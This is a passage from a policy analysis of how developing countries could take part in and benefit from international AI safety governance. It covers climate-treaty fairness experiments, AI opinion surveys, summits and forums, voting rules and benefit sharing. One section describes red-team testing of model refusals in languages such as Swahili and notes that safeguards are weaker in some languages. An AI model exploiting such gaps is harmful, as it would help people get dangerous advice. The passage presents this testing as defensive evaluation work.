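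Wheeler, drawing on the philosopher Martin Hollis, objects that calculation of this sort isn't trust. A purely self-interested actor will exploit a partner whenever it gains by doing so, and trust requires someone who would sometimes give up that gain. A treaty can work without this kind of trust, since Kenya needs the promised access whatever the donor's reasons for providing it. But the objection has some force for an agreement meant to last decades, because a donor that keeps its word only while it benefits may stop after the next election.

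### Does fairness change support for agreements?

People sometimes reject unfair offers that would leave them better off. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Across many experiments, players reject offers of less than a fifth of the money about half the time. If governments behaved like this, some would refuse a treaty they trusted and would gain from because they thought it unfair.

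Alessandro Tavoni, Astrid Dannenberg and colleagues (2011) studied unequal players in a game modelled on climate talks. Groups of six students started with €40 each and had ten rounds to pay €120 into a common account. If a group fell short, its members had a 50% chance of losing everything they had left. In unequal groups, the first three rounds took €12 from half the players and nothing from the rest.

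Five of the ten equal groups reached the target, but only two of the ten unequal ones did. When players could announce in advance how much they intended to give, seven equal and six unequal groups succeeded. In successful groups, the richer players tended to make up for the inequality early. Inequality seems to make cooperation harder, and communication seems to help a lot. But with only ten groups of each kind, a difference of three groups could easily be due to chance.

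Survey experiments on real policy questions are much larger. For *Public Support for Global Climate Cooperation*, Bechtel and Scheve (2012) surveyed 2,000 people each in France, Germany and the United Kingdom and 2,500 in the United States. Each person saw four pairs of imaginary climate treaties and chose one from each pair. Because a computer assigned the treaties' features at random, Bechtel and Scheve could estimate how much each feature changed support.

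| Change in the treaty | Change in support |
|---|---|
| Cost rises from 0.5% to 1% of GDP | −10 points |
| Countries pay according to current emissions, instead of only rich countries paying | +5 to 7 points |
| 80 countries join instead of 20 | +9 points |
| 160 countries join instead of 20 | +15 points |

Cost had the largest effect on support, which was about 25 points lower at 2% of GDP than at 0.5%. How countries shared the cost also mattered, about as much as a change in cost of a quarter to a third of a percent of GDP. The least popular rule was that only rich countries pay. Having rich countries pay more than poor ones was about as popular as having countries pay according to their emissions. Voters in these four countries evidently accept that rich countries should do more, provided that poorer ones do something. This is closer to the ozone treaty, which delayed poorer countries'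 duties, than to Kyoto, which exempted them.

The preference for wide membership could come from a sense of fairness or from a belief that larger treaties work better, and there is evidence for both. Bechtel and Scheve used a small game for gift cards to identify respondents who returned generosity, and these respondents were almost twice as sensitive to the number of members as the others. People who cared more about climate cooperation were also more than twice as sensitive as those who cared less. Explaining public opinion requires both interests and fairness. A later paper, *Interests, Norms, and Support for the Provision of Global Public Goods* (Bechtel, Genovese and Scheve, 2017), found that workers in polluting industries were 7 points less supportive of climate cooperation than other workers, while people who were altruistic or returned generosity were about 10 points more supportive.

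Voters in donor countries may also have a different idea of fairness from the one developing countries appeal to. According to Good Authority, a political science website, survey experiments in the United States and Germany suggest that arguments about poor countries' needs or past emissions do little to win support for climate funding, and that splitting the cost fairly among donors does more. An African minister who wants American voters to pay for AI training might get further by citing what Japan and Germany are paying than by appealing to history.

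There is less evidence from countries that would receive the money. In an experiment with 1,459 Indians in 2022–2023, packages of climate aid were more popular if they set money aside for people harmed by climate change or climate policy, and if more developing countries had accepted similar aid. Packages that gave all the money to companies from the donor country were the least popular. Respondents preferred some monitoring to none, and liked joint monitoring by the Indian and donor governments best. They took the survey online, so they were richer and better educated than most Indians.

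None of these experiments shows how a government would act. Respondents had to choose between two treaties, whereas a government can reject both. It also has to deal with steelmakers, coalition partners and rival states, all of whom care more about the details than the average voter does. Politicians rarely discuss a global carbon price that would fund a basic income for everyone in the world, although surveys of about 40,000 people in 20 countries found majority support for it.

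Ratification records show what governments do. Thomas Bernauer, Anna Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) examined more than 200 global environmental treaties to see which features were associated with wider membership. Treaties that offered assistance attracted substantially more members, while more specific obligations were associated with fewer. Monitoring and enforcement did not seem to deter countries from joining.

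That is encouraging for an AI safety agreement that combines inspections with help, but it doesn't show why the help matters. A country might join because aid outweighs its losses, pays for the staff it lacks or makes the terms look fair. Negotiators also don't add aid at random. The comparison would understate the effect of aid if they offer it when they expect poor countries to refuse, and overstate it if they offer it when everyone already wants a wide treaty. Ratifying a treaty is also much easier than complying with it, so a country that joins may not comply.

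### What do surveys on AI measure?

Recent surveys mostly find more enthusiasm for AI in poorer countries. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) report in *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* that 57% of people in emerging economies are willing to trust AI systems, against 39% in advanced ones. In all 47 countries they studied, a clear majority supports international law and regulation on AI, and 70% of all respondents think AI needs regulation. But people in emerging economies are more likely to think existing safeguards are adequate, so they may see less need for a new treaty.

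The 2021 world poll that the Carnegie Endowment cites found the opposite pattern, perhaps because it predates ChatGPT. The samples also differ, because Gillespie and colleagues used online panels, which miss people without internet access, including about two-thirds of Kenyans.

*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) comes closer to measuring trust between countries. In early 2025 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted various governments to regulate AI effectively. It interviewed people face to face in most of the poorer countries. The table shows the share with at least some trust.

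| Country surveyed | Own country | EU | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 89% | 44% | 64% | 27% |
| Indonesia | 74% | 58% | 54% | 64% |
| South Africa | 64% | 42% | 50% | 57% |
| Kenya | 54% | 58% | 62% | 61% |
| Nigeria | 46% | 72% | 79% | 79% |
| Mexico | 50% | 35% | 24% | 38% |
| Brazil | 36% | 26% | 35% | 32% |
| Germany | 70% | 71% | 33% | 23% |
| France | 47% | 47% | 21% | 17% |

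People in several developing countries trust the United States on AI far more than its European allies do. Kenyans and Nigerians trust it more than they trust their own governments. Latin Americans are much more sceptical, so there is no single public opinion across developing countries.

The figures probably reflect general goodwill more than a judgment about AI rules. Fewer than half of Kenyans and Indians said they had heard even a little about AI, yet more than 60% in both countries trusted the United States to regulate it. Trust also varied strongly with people's opinion of the United States. In Turkey, 57% of those who viewed it favourably trusted it on AI, compared with 12% of those who did not. The interviews took place before Washington withdrew two frontier models from foreign users overnight, and before the November 2026 chip rule.

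Even an up-to-date survey of the public would not measure a government's trust in a treaty. A Nigerian who trusts the United States to make AI safe may have no view on whether it would pay for a data centre in Lagos. Her foreign minister has to consider whether it would, and remembers that climate money came late. Governments' choices so far have not closely followed public opinion either. Nigerians trusted both the United States and China more than any other public surveyed, but Nigeria neither signed the Finnish–Norwegian call nor appears on SESEC's list of WAICO members. Brazil joined WAICO although only 32% of Brazilians trust China on AI.

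Public opinion probably limits what governments can do more than it shows what they think. Kenya's president could sign an AI safety agreement with the United States without much risk of angering voters, while Mexico's president might have to explain the decision to them. In India, where 89% trust their own country to regulate AI, a government that refused an international regulator could expect plenty of support at home.

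Broader polls suggest that voters would at least not block an agreement. Global Nation's *At its darkest hour, is internationalism back?* (2026), a survey of 22,000 people in 31 countries, found that support for international cooperation rose in 2026 after several years of decline. In a poll of 18,000 people in 15 countries, including India, Nigeria and Brazil, just over a third put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years (GZERO Media, 2026). Neither poll measured what people would give up for an agreement, and Bechtel and Scheve's results suggest that support would fall once people knew what it would require of them.

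### When fairness is a bargaining tool

A cynic would say that governments talk about equity to get money or to avoid scrutiny, and there is good evidence that interests shape which principles they find fair. Lange, Löschel and colleagues (2010), in *On the self-interested use of equity in international climate negotiations*, surveyed people around the world who worked on climate policy. Respondents largely saw each region as supporting the fairness rules that would cost it less. *A fair share* (2013) found that ordinary citizens in both the United States and China also generally preferred the rule for sharing climate costs that was cheapest for their own country.

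This applies to rich countries at least as much as to poor ones, and it doesn't make the arguments wrong. Bangladesh would gain from a rule that the largest past emitters should pay most, but the rule would still be reasonable. Negotiators still need to know whether a government that complains about fairness would join a fairer agreement, and a few tests could help them find out.

One way to tell distrust from differing interests is to offer a choice between earlier help and more help. In the joining model, a government that thinks delivery is only 20% likely would accept the deal that pays 3 of the 10 in advance. It would reject a deal that raised the promise from 10 to 15 but paid everything later, because that deal is worth accepting only if delivery is at least 25% likely. A government that was 90% confident and simply wanted more money would choose the 15. A government that doubts a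 promise has good reason to ask for cash, so asking for money is not in itself a sign of bad faith. India's demand in Baku for $600 billion a year in grants is hard to interpret because India was asking for both a better form of payment and a much larger sum.

Negotiators can also test whether an objection is sincere by removing its stated cause. China and India joined the ozone treaty soon after its members offered them a fund, so their complaint about costs was probably sincere. If a government objects to AI inspectors because American data centres are exempt, it should drop the objection once inspectors enter those data centres. If it then finds a new objection, it may be protecting a surveillance or military programme. Confidential papers can reveal a government's motives, as they did for India's position on the NPT, but they usually become public decades too late.

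A government's willingness to apply its principle when it has to give something up is also revealing. India could support its case for fair access by reserving some of its 38,000 chips for researchers in Nepal and Bhutan. China could support its case for developing countries by accepting a fixed share of the cost of helping them, instead of offering aid on its own terms.

The hardest case is a government that appeals to national dignity to escape scrutiny at home. A ruler who buys AI to watch journalists will describe foreign inspectors as colonial, and some of his citizens will agree, but others may want the inspectors more than he does. The Indians who preferred joint monitoring of climate aid were considering solar farms and flood defences, not police cameras, but their answers suggest that a minister who rejects outside checks may not speak for the public.

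## Who has a say in AI governance, and how could participation be made fairer?

A government that had no part in writing a rule may keep objecting to it even after getting better terms and reliable promises. Attendance at AI meetings has grown quickly. In 2023, 28 countries backed the first summit's declaration, and in July 2026 delegations from 163 countries came to a UN meeting in Geneva. But far fewer governments have drafted a text or had a vote on one.

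### The main forums

The British government began the series of AI summits at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and chose the guests. Digital Watch's *The Bletchley declaration on AI safety* lists China, Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda among the 28 countries that supported the declaration. Developing countries were present from the start, though only three of Africa's 54 states attended.

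At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, a much smaller group of ten rich countries and the EU issued the leaders' declaration, which Digital Watch's *Seoul declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* reproduces. Ministers from 27 countries, including Kenya, Nigeria and Indonesia, backed a separate statement. France hosted the third summit in February 2025 with India as co-chair, and about 60 governments signed its statement, though the United States and the United Kingdom refused. In New Delhi a year later, 86 countries, including the United States and China, signed that summit's statement, according to The Daily Tribune's *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'*.

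The Seoul summit also led to a network of national AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models. The Fiji Times' *US to convene global AI safety summit in November* lists the founding members as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

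Companies signed the Paris Call of November 2026 alongside governments. Stanciuc counted six countries and ten companies among the first signatories. The Dutch government's list from the same day had nine countries, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The US Treasury Secretary took part in the talks, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta.

Standards bodies get less attention, but governments often copy their standards into laws and purchasing rules. Each participating country has one vote on the main international committee on AI standards, which belongs jointly to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). But experts draft the standards, and companies pay many of them. A country without experts can mostly just approve or reject what others wrote.

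The UN General Assembly set up two new AI bodies in August 2025. One is a scientific panel of 40 people, co-chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. At the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026), Secretary-General António Guterres called it the first global, fully independent scientific body of its kind. The panel assesses evidence but cannot set rules. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which held its first session in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. Its mandate is to discuss cooperation and share good practice, according to the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*.

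| Forum | Countries taking part | UN members absent | Who drafts | What governments decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley summit, 2023 | 28 | 165 | The UK, as host | Whether to sign |
| Seoul leaders' declaration, 2024 | 10 | 183 | South Korea and the UK, as co-hosts | Whether to sign |
| New Delhi summit, 2026 | 86 | 107 | India, as host | Whether to sign |
| Safety institute network, at its founding | 9 | 184 | Member institutes | Shared methods and joint tests |
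| Paris Call, by 23 November 2026 | 18 | 175 | France, as host | Whether to sign |
| ISO/IEC committee on AI | About 40 with a vote | About 150 | Experts, many from companies | Whether to approve each standard |
| UN scientific panel | 40 individuals | – | The panel | Who sits on the panel |
| UN Global Dialogue, 2026 | 163 | 30 | The co-chairs | Nothing binding |

The EU took part in Bletchley, Seoul and the institute network, so the table overstates the absence of its smaller members. Hosts also consult other governments before a summit, so "who drafts" refers to whoever had the final say. The pattern is still fairly clear, because the forum with the widest attendance makes no decisions, and at the summits most countries can only accept or reject a text.

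### Had 111 countries never discussed AI?

According to allAfrica, Guterres said in November 2026 that 111 of the countries at the Geneva Dialogue had never taken part in any discussion on AI. The article does not explain how he reached that number, and the claim cannot be literally true.

The claim that 111 of the 163 countries at the Geneva meeting were newcomers is inconsistent with the number that had signed the New Delhi declaration five months earlier. It would mean that only 52 had any earlier experience. But 86 countries signed the declaration and 30 UN members missed the Geneva meeting, so at least 56 signatories must have been there. The conflict remains if attendance was higher. *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), published by the German political foundation FES, gives a figure of more than 170 countries. If 170 attended, 59 would have had earlier experience, but at least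 63 of them had signed in New Delhi.

Guterres may have meant something narrower. In 2024, *Governing AI for Humanity*, a report by the UN's AI Advisory Body, found that 118 countries were outside all seven main AI initiatives. If 111 of them came to Geneva, that would explain his figure, but the figure would be two years out of date.

### Attending and influencing

Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, described the Dialogue as a place where every government has a seat at the table, according to the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. But a seat does not give a government much time to speak. If each of the 163 delegations in Geneva had spoken for three minutes, they would have used about eight hours of the two-day meeting before any of the more than 1,000 other organisations present spoke.

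Participants did not negotiate a text at the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. IT-Online reports that the co-chairs, El Salvador and Estonia, held about six months of consultations beforehand and then wrote a summary. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* lists the summary's recurring themes, which include AI divides, capacity and infrastructure, human rights and the protection of children. Many of these are priorities for developing countries, so the consultations probably had some effect on the summary, but it does not oblige anyone to act on them.

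About 50 people took part in the Paris talks, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. Parts of the Paris Call apply only to frontier developers, who promise to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Those developers had obvious reasons to care about such wording. OpenAI probably had more influence over the text than any African government did, though nobody has published the drafts.

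A useful test of a country's influence on a text is whether the text would have been different if the country had not attended. Most countries would fail this test for most AI texts so far. L'Orient Today's *UN chief urges global AI governance, warns against letting technology vibe-code future* reports that Guterres told the Geneva meeting that most countries "have had no say in decisions that will shape their futures". That complaint is much easier to defend than his figure of 111.

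### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The Bletchley Declaration was mainly about the dangers of frontier AI, including catastrophic harm, and international development was a minor topic. Resilience Intel's *Bletchley Park* (2023) quotes the signatories' hope for approaches that "could help developing countries strengthen AI capacity building", and notes that the declaration does not clearly state that all countries should develop advanced AI within safe limits.

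By February 2026 the order of priorities had reversed. India called its meeting the AI Impact Summit, and Digital Watch's *Keynote-António Guterres* (2026) describes it as the first summit of the series in the Global South. The declaration said that "AI's promise is best realised only when its benefits are shared by humanity". A British or American host would probably not have put shared benefits first. The Daily Tribune reports that the declaration listed voluntary initiatives but made no concrete commitments to regulate AI, and that critics called it too generic to protect the public. Several leading developers separately promised to share data on how people use AI and to improve testing in more languages.

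This shows that India could change a text when it was the host. It is much weaker evidence that Rwanda, which also attended the Bletchley summit, could change one. A host decides the theme, invites the speakers and circulates the first draft. Very few developing countries have the money or standing to hold a summit for dozens of governments.

Safety may have lost ground because more countries came to the summits. The timing partly fits, since the largest summit produced one of the vaguest texts. Narrower meetings have also been better at getting specific promises. At Seoul, 16 companies agreed to publish how they would manage severe risks from frontier models, including the level of risk at which they would stop. No wider summit since has produced a comparable safety promise.

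But much of the retreat from safety began in rich countries. The ten governments that wrote the Seoul declaration had already put "innovative and inclusive" beside "safe" in its title. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and a few months later the US government removed "safety" from its institute's name. The international network of these institutes, whose only founding member from the developing world was Kenya, then did the same. At the Paris summit, the American vice president attacked excessive regulation. Wider participation probably had some effect on the New Delhi text, but a change of government in Washington looks like a larger cause of the overall shift.

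A subtler version of the complaint is that newcomers change what "safety" means. The Elders, a group of former leaders that Nelson Mandela founded, want AI safety to include social, political and economic effects. In APC's *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026), two coalitions of civil society groups made five demands of the Geneva Dialogue: an end to what they call AI extractivism, differentiated responsibilities, accountability for companies, fairer data rules and public computing power. None of the five is about testing frontier models or keeping them under control.

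These are legitimate subjects for international talks, but a meeting that covers all of them has less time to discuss loss of control over AI. The practical solution is to keep separate agendas, each handled by different officials. Otherwise a government could agree on data rules and claim that as progress on AI safety.

### The Bridgetown summit

Barbados and the UN co-hosted a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. Barbados was probably chosen largely because of its prime minister, Mia Mottley. She has led the Bridgetown Initiative, a campaign to reform international development lending, since 2022, and she had argued at the UN in September that every state should help shape AI rules. Barbados also has no frontier developer to protect. The World Bank classes it as a high-income country, but it negotiates alongside developing countries and, like them, depends on foreign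 models.

Gill said before the summit that many countries cannot test models that others have built or respond when something goes wrong. Citing World Bank figures, he said high-income countries have 500 incident response teams in total, while low-income countries have six (Global Issues). Mottley argued in Bridgetown that safety and inclusion are inseparable, because a country that cannot understand or supervise AI systems cannot protect its people. More than 250 representatives took part, according to Xinhua, compared with the about 150 the organisers had expected. The United States planned to send a senior diplomat, and Chinese experts were due to attend.

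The summit's organisers had not planned a negotiated text, but it did issue a Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants also wanted stronger institutions for managing AI risks, shared regional computing, and support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. Xinhua's summary gives no funding amounts or deadlines.

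Guterres supplied a deadline himself. He asked governments to develop a "globally inclusive and principles-based multilateral framework for AI risk management" within a year, with independent oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). It would cover:

- shared safety measures, standards and basic transparency requirements
- common approaches to testing
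- independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models
- help for every country to put these into practice

At the closing press conference, however, he called on governments to "begin discussions" on the framework. A single meeting could satisfy that request, so by November 2027 supporters might consider the result a success even if others consider it a failure.

The proposed framework is also voluntary, so it would not give anyone the right to examine Anthropic's or OpenAI's models, which independent oversight of those companies requires. Gill stressed that the framework would be neither a treaty nor regulation, and that countries could use it to build their own safety systems. The United States published a voluntary guide with almost the same name, the AI Risk Management Framework, in January 2023, about 18 months after asking the public for ideas. A year is not long for almost 200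 governments to produce a guide together, let alone agree on which of them can inspect whom.

Guterres spoke of comparable evaluations, common terms and shared lessons from serious incidents, and a modest version of this is achievable. Experts could draft a standard incident form and a common test report in a few months, and a six-person ministry could use both. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so someone else will have to finish the work. Governments had not yet chosen his successor when the summit met.

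Bridgetown is nevertheless good evidence against the idea that developing countries always push safety aside. Finland's transport ministry took the main message to be that developers should build human-centred, well-governed AI and that its benefits should be shared more evenly. Its minister said the summit had heeded the Finnish–Norwegian Call for Control, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*. Thirty-two states now support that call, 12 more than when it began.

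### Paying for delegates and negotiating as a region

Sebastian Bastian, the Bahamas' innovation minister, wants global AI initiatives to include small island states from the start, and has warned that access to the technology means little without the capacity to use it (The Tribune's *Bastian* (2026)). One way to include them is to pay for their delegates to attend meetings, as the UN's climate secretariat does for poorer countries. At $6,000 a trip, sending two people from each of 130 developing countries to two meetings a year would cost only about $3.1 million.

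Funding travel alone does little, though. From 2004, a trust fund paid for more than 2,000 people from developing countries to attend meetings of the Codex Alimentarius, the body that writes international food standards. Attendance rose, but delegates who came without data or a team at home often had little to contribute. In its second phase, the fund moved towards building national teams. An AI fund could start by paying for two or three permanent specialists in each ministry. Donors should not choose these specialists, or other governments will suspect the specialists of speaking for the donors.

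Even then, Fiji could not follow every committee, but a regional negotiating group would let it and its neighbours divide the work and speak through one delegate. Abungu and colleagues want developing countries to form coalitions on highly capable AI, and the African Union is the obvious candidate for Africa. The best precedent is the Alliance of Small Island States, which has 39 members. In 1994 it put forward the first draft of what became the Kyoto Protocol, and in 2015 it helped get the 1.5°C goal into the Paris Agreement. Its members had few votes and little economic power, but they had a common position, good lawyers and a text ready before anyone else.

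Neighbouring countries may disagree more about AI than about rising seas. Within Africa, Kenya wants investment in data centres, the DR Congo wants a return on its minerals, and many smaller states mainly want tools for clinics and farms. A group that needs all of them to agree will either be slow or adopt the position of its strongest member. Letting members dissent publicly on single issues would help, as would rotating the spokesperson so that South Africa or Nigeria does not always hold the job.

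### Testing models

A small country can also gain influence by knowing something that larger ones don't. Few people in London or San Francisco can easily tell whether a model gives dangerous advice in Kikuyu. The day before the Bridgetown summit, the UN's scientific panel published a brief recommending that countries test models in their own languages to see where the models fail or are unsafe.

Such a test is fairly simple to run. Translators turn several hundred harmful requests into natural Swahili, testers give the model each request in both languages, and native speakers judge the answers. Suppose the model refuses 95% of the requests in English and 85% in Swahili. With 500 requests in each language, the margin of error on that ten-point gap is about four points, so the weakness is almost certainly real. With only 50 requests in each, the margin is about 12 points, and the company could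 reasonably attribute the gap to chance.

The safety institutes have already tried a version of this. In 2025 they tested two models in ten languages, including Swahili, Telugu and Malay, and found that both the safeguards and the reliability of the AI systems grading the answers varied by language. Native speakers were therefore needed to judge the results as well as to translate. The risks of such testing are manageable. Publishing the exact requests that worked would help criminals, so testers should give them to the company first. Richer institutes could also treat the Kenyans as cheap translators and decide alone what to test. To prevent that, each institute should choose some of the tests and be named on the results.

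Most developing countries have too few specialists for a national safety institute. Some researchers have suggested regional institutes, which would let these countries pool their specialists. Ten countries that each paid for four people could have an institute of 40. African countries did something similar in 2017 with the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention, which coordinates responses to epidemics across the continent.

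Anyone can test a model that is on the market, but a regional institute would still need the developer's permission to test one before release, and an African institute has much less bargaining power than the American or British one. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* found general agreement at the 2026 meetings on the need for independent evaluators beyond the safety institutes and for more data on how people use AI, but it also noted obstacles to collecting that data. If the institute network admitted regional members on equal terms, companies would find it harder to deal only with the richest institutes. Location would matter too, since an institute in Abu Dhabi or Shanghai might seem to serve its host country's interests.

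### Votes and chairs

A future AI body will have to decide which tests count or which laboratories can run them. If it copied the ozone fund's voting rule, a decision would need ten of the 14 votes, including at least four from developing countries and four from developed countries. Four countries from either group could then block a decision.

The effect of that power depends on what happens when the board cannot agree. Four members can delay a useful product if models need the board's approval before going on the market, or keep a dangerous one available if models stay on sale until the board restricts them. For urgent dangers, it would be safer to let a smaller majority impose a short restriction and require the full majority to extend it.

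Dividing the seats between rich and poor countries would also suit AI badly. It would group China with developing countries although China trains frontier models, and Portugal with the United States although Portugal trains none. It would be better to divide the seats between countries that have frontier developers and countries that don't. Some of the second group's seats would then need to be reserved for poor countries, because European governments might otherwise take most of them.

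Co-chairs from developing countries are much easier to arrange, and the UN already uses them. The co-chairs of the Dialogue wrote the only official account of what more than 160 delegations said. The contrast between Copenhagen and Cancún suggests that who holds the chair can matter a lot.

Co-chairing the Dialogue has drawbacks. A chair must be neutral, so El Salvador could not press its own case as hard as Brazil could from the floor. Small missions to the UN also rely on the secretariat for drafting, and a large donor can pressure them privately. Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) suggests that the Dialogue's new co-chairs should let the scientific panel's work guide their consultations. That would give them some protection, because a chair who puts loss of control on the agenda could cite the work of 40 experts from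 around the world.

### The case against universal forums

Several governments want to go further than talks. At the General Assembly in September 2026, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Türkiye called for a UN convention on AI, according to Jahangir and Hendrix. A convention that every state negotiates would best satisfy the demand for a say in AI governance.

But it would be slow. In September 2024, governments agreed to create the Global Dialogue, which first met 22 months later. At the historical rate, the compute needed to reach a given capability would have fallen by a factor of seven or eight in that time. The second session will be in New York in May 2027, according to Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*.

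A text that 193 governments have to agree on might also be weak, because the least willing government often determines how strong it is. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) notes that governments and companies disagree about the risks, the safeguards and who should set them. The United States and China, which have the most control over frontier AI, are among the governments least willing to accept outside supervision. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the scientific panel by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. An AFP report on the Bridgetown proposal, published in The Express Tribune, describes international regulation as little more than a pipe dream while Washington and Beijing compete.

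These are good reasons not to negotiate a limit on training compute among 193 states, but much weaker reasons to abandon the Dialogue. It costs little, and its organisers designed it to complement other forums. Urvashi Aneja and Aarushi Gupta, of the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab, see it as a rare opportunity as other avenues for cooperation shrink (Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*). Governments that were not invited to Paris can also use the Dialogue to ask those that attended what they agreed to.

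One compromise is for a small group to write the rules and open them to everyone later, as happened with the Budapest Convention on cybercrime. European governments drafted it with the United States, Canada, Japan and South Africa, and opened it for signature in 2001. About 80 countries have joined, but India has stayed out, and its officials have complained that it had no part in the drafting. Brazil joined only in 2022. Russia campaigned for a rival UN convention, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024. Human rights groups consider the UN convention much more dangerous because it could help governments pursue their critics abroad.

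The number of governments behind the Paris Call doubled from nine to 18 in two weeks, but the nine that joined later signed a text that others had already finished. This matters little while the Call is voluntary, but it would matter a great deal if France made the Call's principles a condition of market access, as President Macron has proposed.

A small group could avoid most of the trouble by including some developing countries, such as India, Brazil, Kenya and Barbados, when it begins drafting. It should also publish its drafts and the conditions for joining, and promise a full review after two or three years in which late joiners have the same vote as founders. That promise is the most convincing because it requires the founders to give up the most. If the founders fear that newcomers would weaken the safety rules, they could require a larger majority to loosen a rule than to tighten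 it.

The Dialogue's May 2027 session falls halfway through the year that Guterres has asked for. If a group published a draft framework in March, the other governments would have two months to study it and could then object at a public meeting while there was still time to change the text.

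## Could shared benefits and lighter duties win developing countries' support?

A government that helped write an AI safety agreement may still refuse to sign if it would lose more than it gained. Rich states could improve the bargain through benefit sharing, which means giving other states money, compute, model access or know-how, often on condition that they accept rules. Rich states could also take on heavier duties than they ask of poorer states.

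### What rich states could share

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group, distinguishes three motives for sharing. A donor may want to help poorer countries grow economically, to help them develop and regulate AI on their own terms, or to gain allies and customers. A donor that mainly wants growth might send cash, while one that wants influence has reason to prefer a benefit it can withdraw.

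The table compares the main options. The ratings are rough judgments that draw on the paper's discussion.

| Form of sharing | Cost to the giver | How fast the giver can withdraw it | How much it could aid misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | High | Future payments at any time, past ones never | Little |
| Cloud computing | Moderate | Within minutes | Some, but the provider can monitor it |
| Chips in the recipient's country | High | Slowly, if at all | More, because monitoring is harder |
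| Access to a model over the internet | Low per user | Overnight | Some, despite safeguards |
| Open weights | Lost sales | Never | A lot, for the most capable models |
| Skills, data and methods for training models | Low for courses, very high for trade secrets | Never | Little for courses, a lot for frontier methods |
| Testing expertise | Low | Never | Little |

Money is the most flexible benefit to share, because a country can spend it on teachers or power lines if it needs those more than AI. But donors are often reluctant to give it. The UN asks rich countries to spend 0.7% of national income on aid, and only five of 31 donors exceeded that in 2023, according to Dennis and colleagues. Companies could pay instead. In 2019 the American lawyer Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a Windfall Clause, under which AI companies would commit in advance to give away part of any enormous future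 profits. OpenAI had a rule with a similar aim, which capped investors' returns and left the excess to its non-profit parent. It dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025, so developing countries should probably not count on promises of this kind.

Renting 1,000 H100 chips for a year costs about $22 million at an illustrative price of $2.50 per chip per hour. Chips located in Kenya would keep running if relations with the donor worsened, but Kenya would need reliable power and engineers to get much use from them.

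Companies are already widening basic access to models to gain customers. In January 2025, a year of ChatGPT's $20 monthly plan cost at least a fifth of average annual income in low-income countries, and Dennis and colleagues observed that no leading developer charged less in poorer places. Later that year, OpenAI introduced a plan in India for about $5 a month. However, a cheap plan doesn't guarantee that a health ministry will still have access to the model next year.

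People who learn to train models may move abroad. Dennis and colleagues cite an estimate that only a fifth of the AI researchers who trained in India were still there in 2022. People who learn to test models could leave too, but teaching them costs little and also helps whoever provides the training. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* reports that safeguards are weaker in some languages. A criminal anywhere could exploit this with a translation tool, so an American company benefits when Kenyan testers find such a gap first.

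Benefits that a giver can withdraw quickly are safer to share, but recipients can rely on them less. Skills in testing AI and money already paid largely avoid this trade-off, as does software for a single task, such as reading X-rays, if clinics can run their own copies. Dennis and colleagues recommend starting with such applications and basic digital infrastructure because both carry little risk.

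### The proposed UN fund

The largest concrete proposal is a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building. The UN's AI Advisory Body recommended a global fund in 2024, and Secretary-General António Guterres set a target of $3 billion in February 2026 (UN News, 2026). In his speech, published by the United Nations, he said the fund would build skills, data, affordable computing power and "inclusive ecosystems" in developing countries.

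Guterres called this less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue. That is true for the biggest companies, such as Amazon and Apple, but the sum is also small for the recipients. If the more than 130 G77 countries split it equally, each would get about $23 million, roughly enough to rent those 1,000 H100s for a year. That would pay for many testers and teachers, but not for a national AI industry.

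The fund doesn't exist yet. In July 2026 Guterres said he would soon present recommendations for it, and that more than 20 countries had nominated centres for a related training network, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026). On 23 November allAfrica still described the fund as his proposal. None of these accounts mentions a pledge from any government.

Pledges of money would not be enough to win developing countries' support, because the money might not arrive. The United States promised $6 billion for 2023–2025 to the Global Fund that fights AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, but had paid only $3.12 billion when Think Global Health's *The United States Maintains Its Global Fund Commitment* appeared. The Global Fund is more than 20 years old and treats millions of people. A new AI fund would have much less of a record to justify its funding when budgets tightened.

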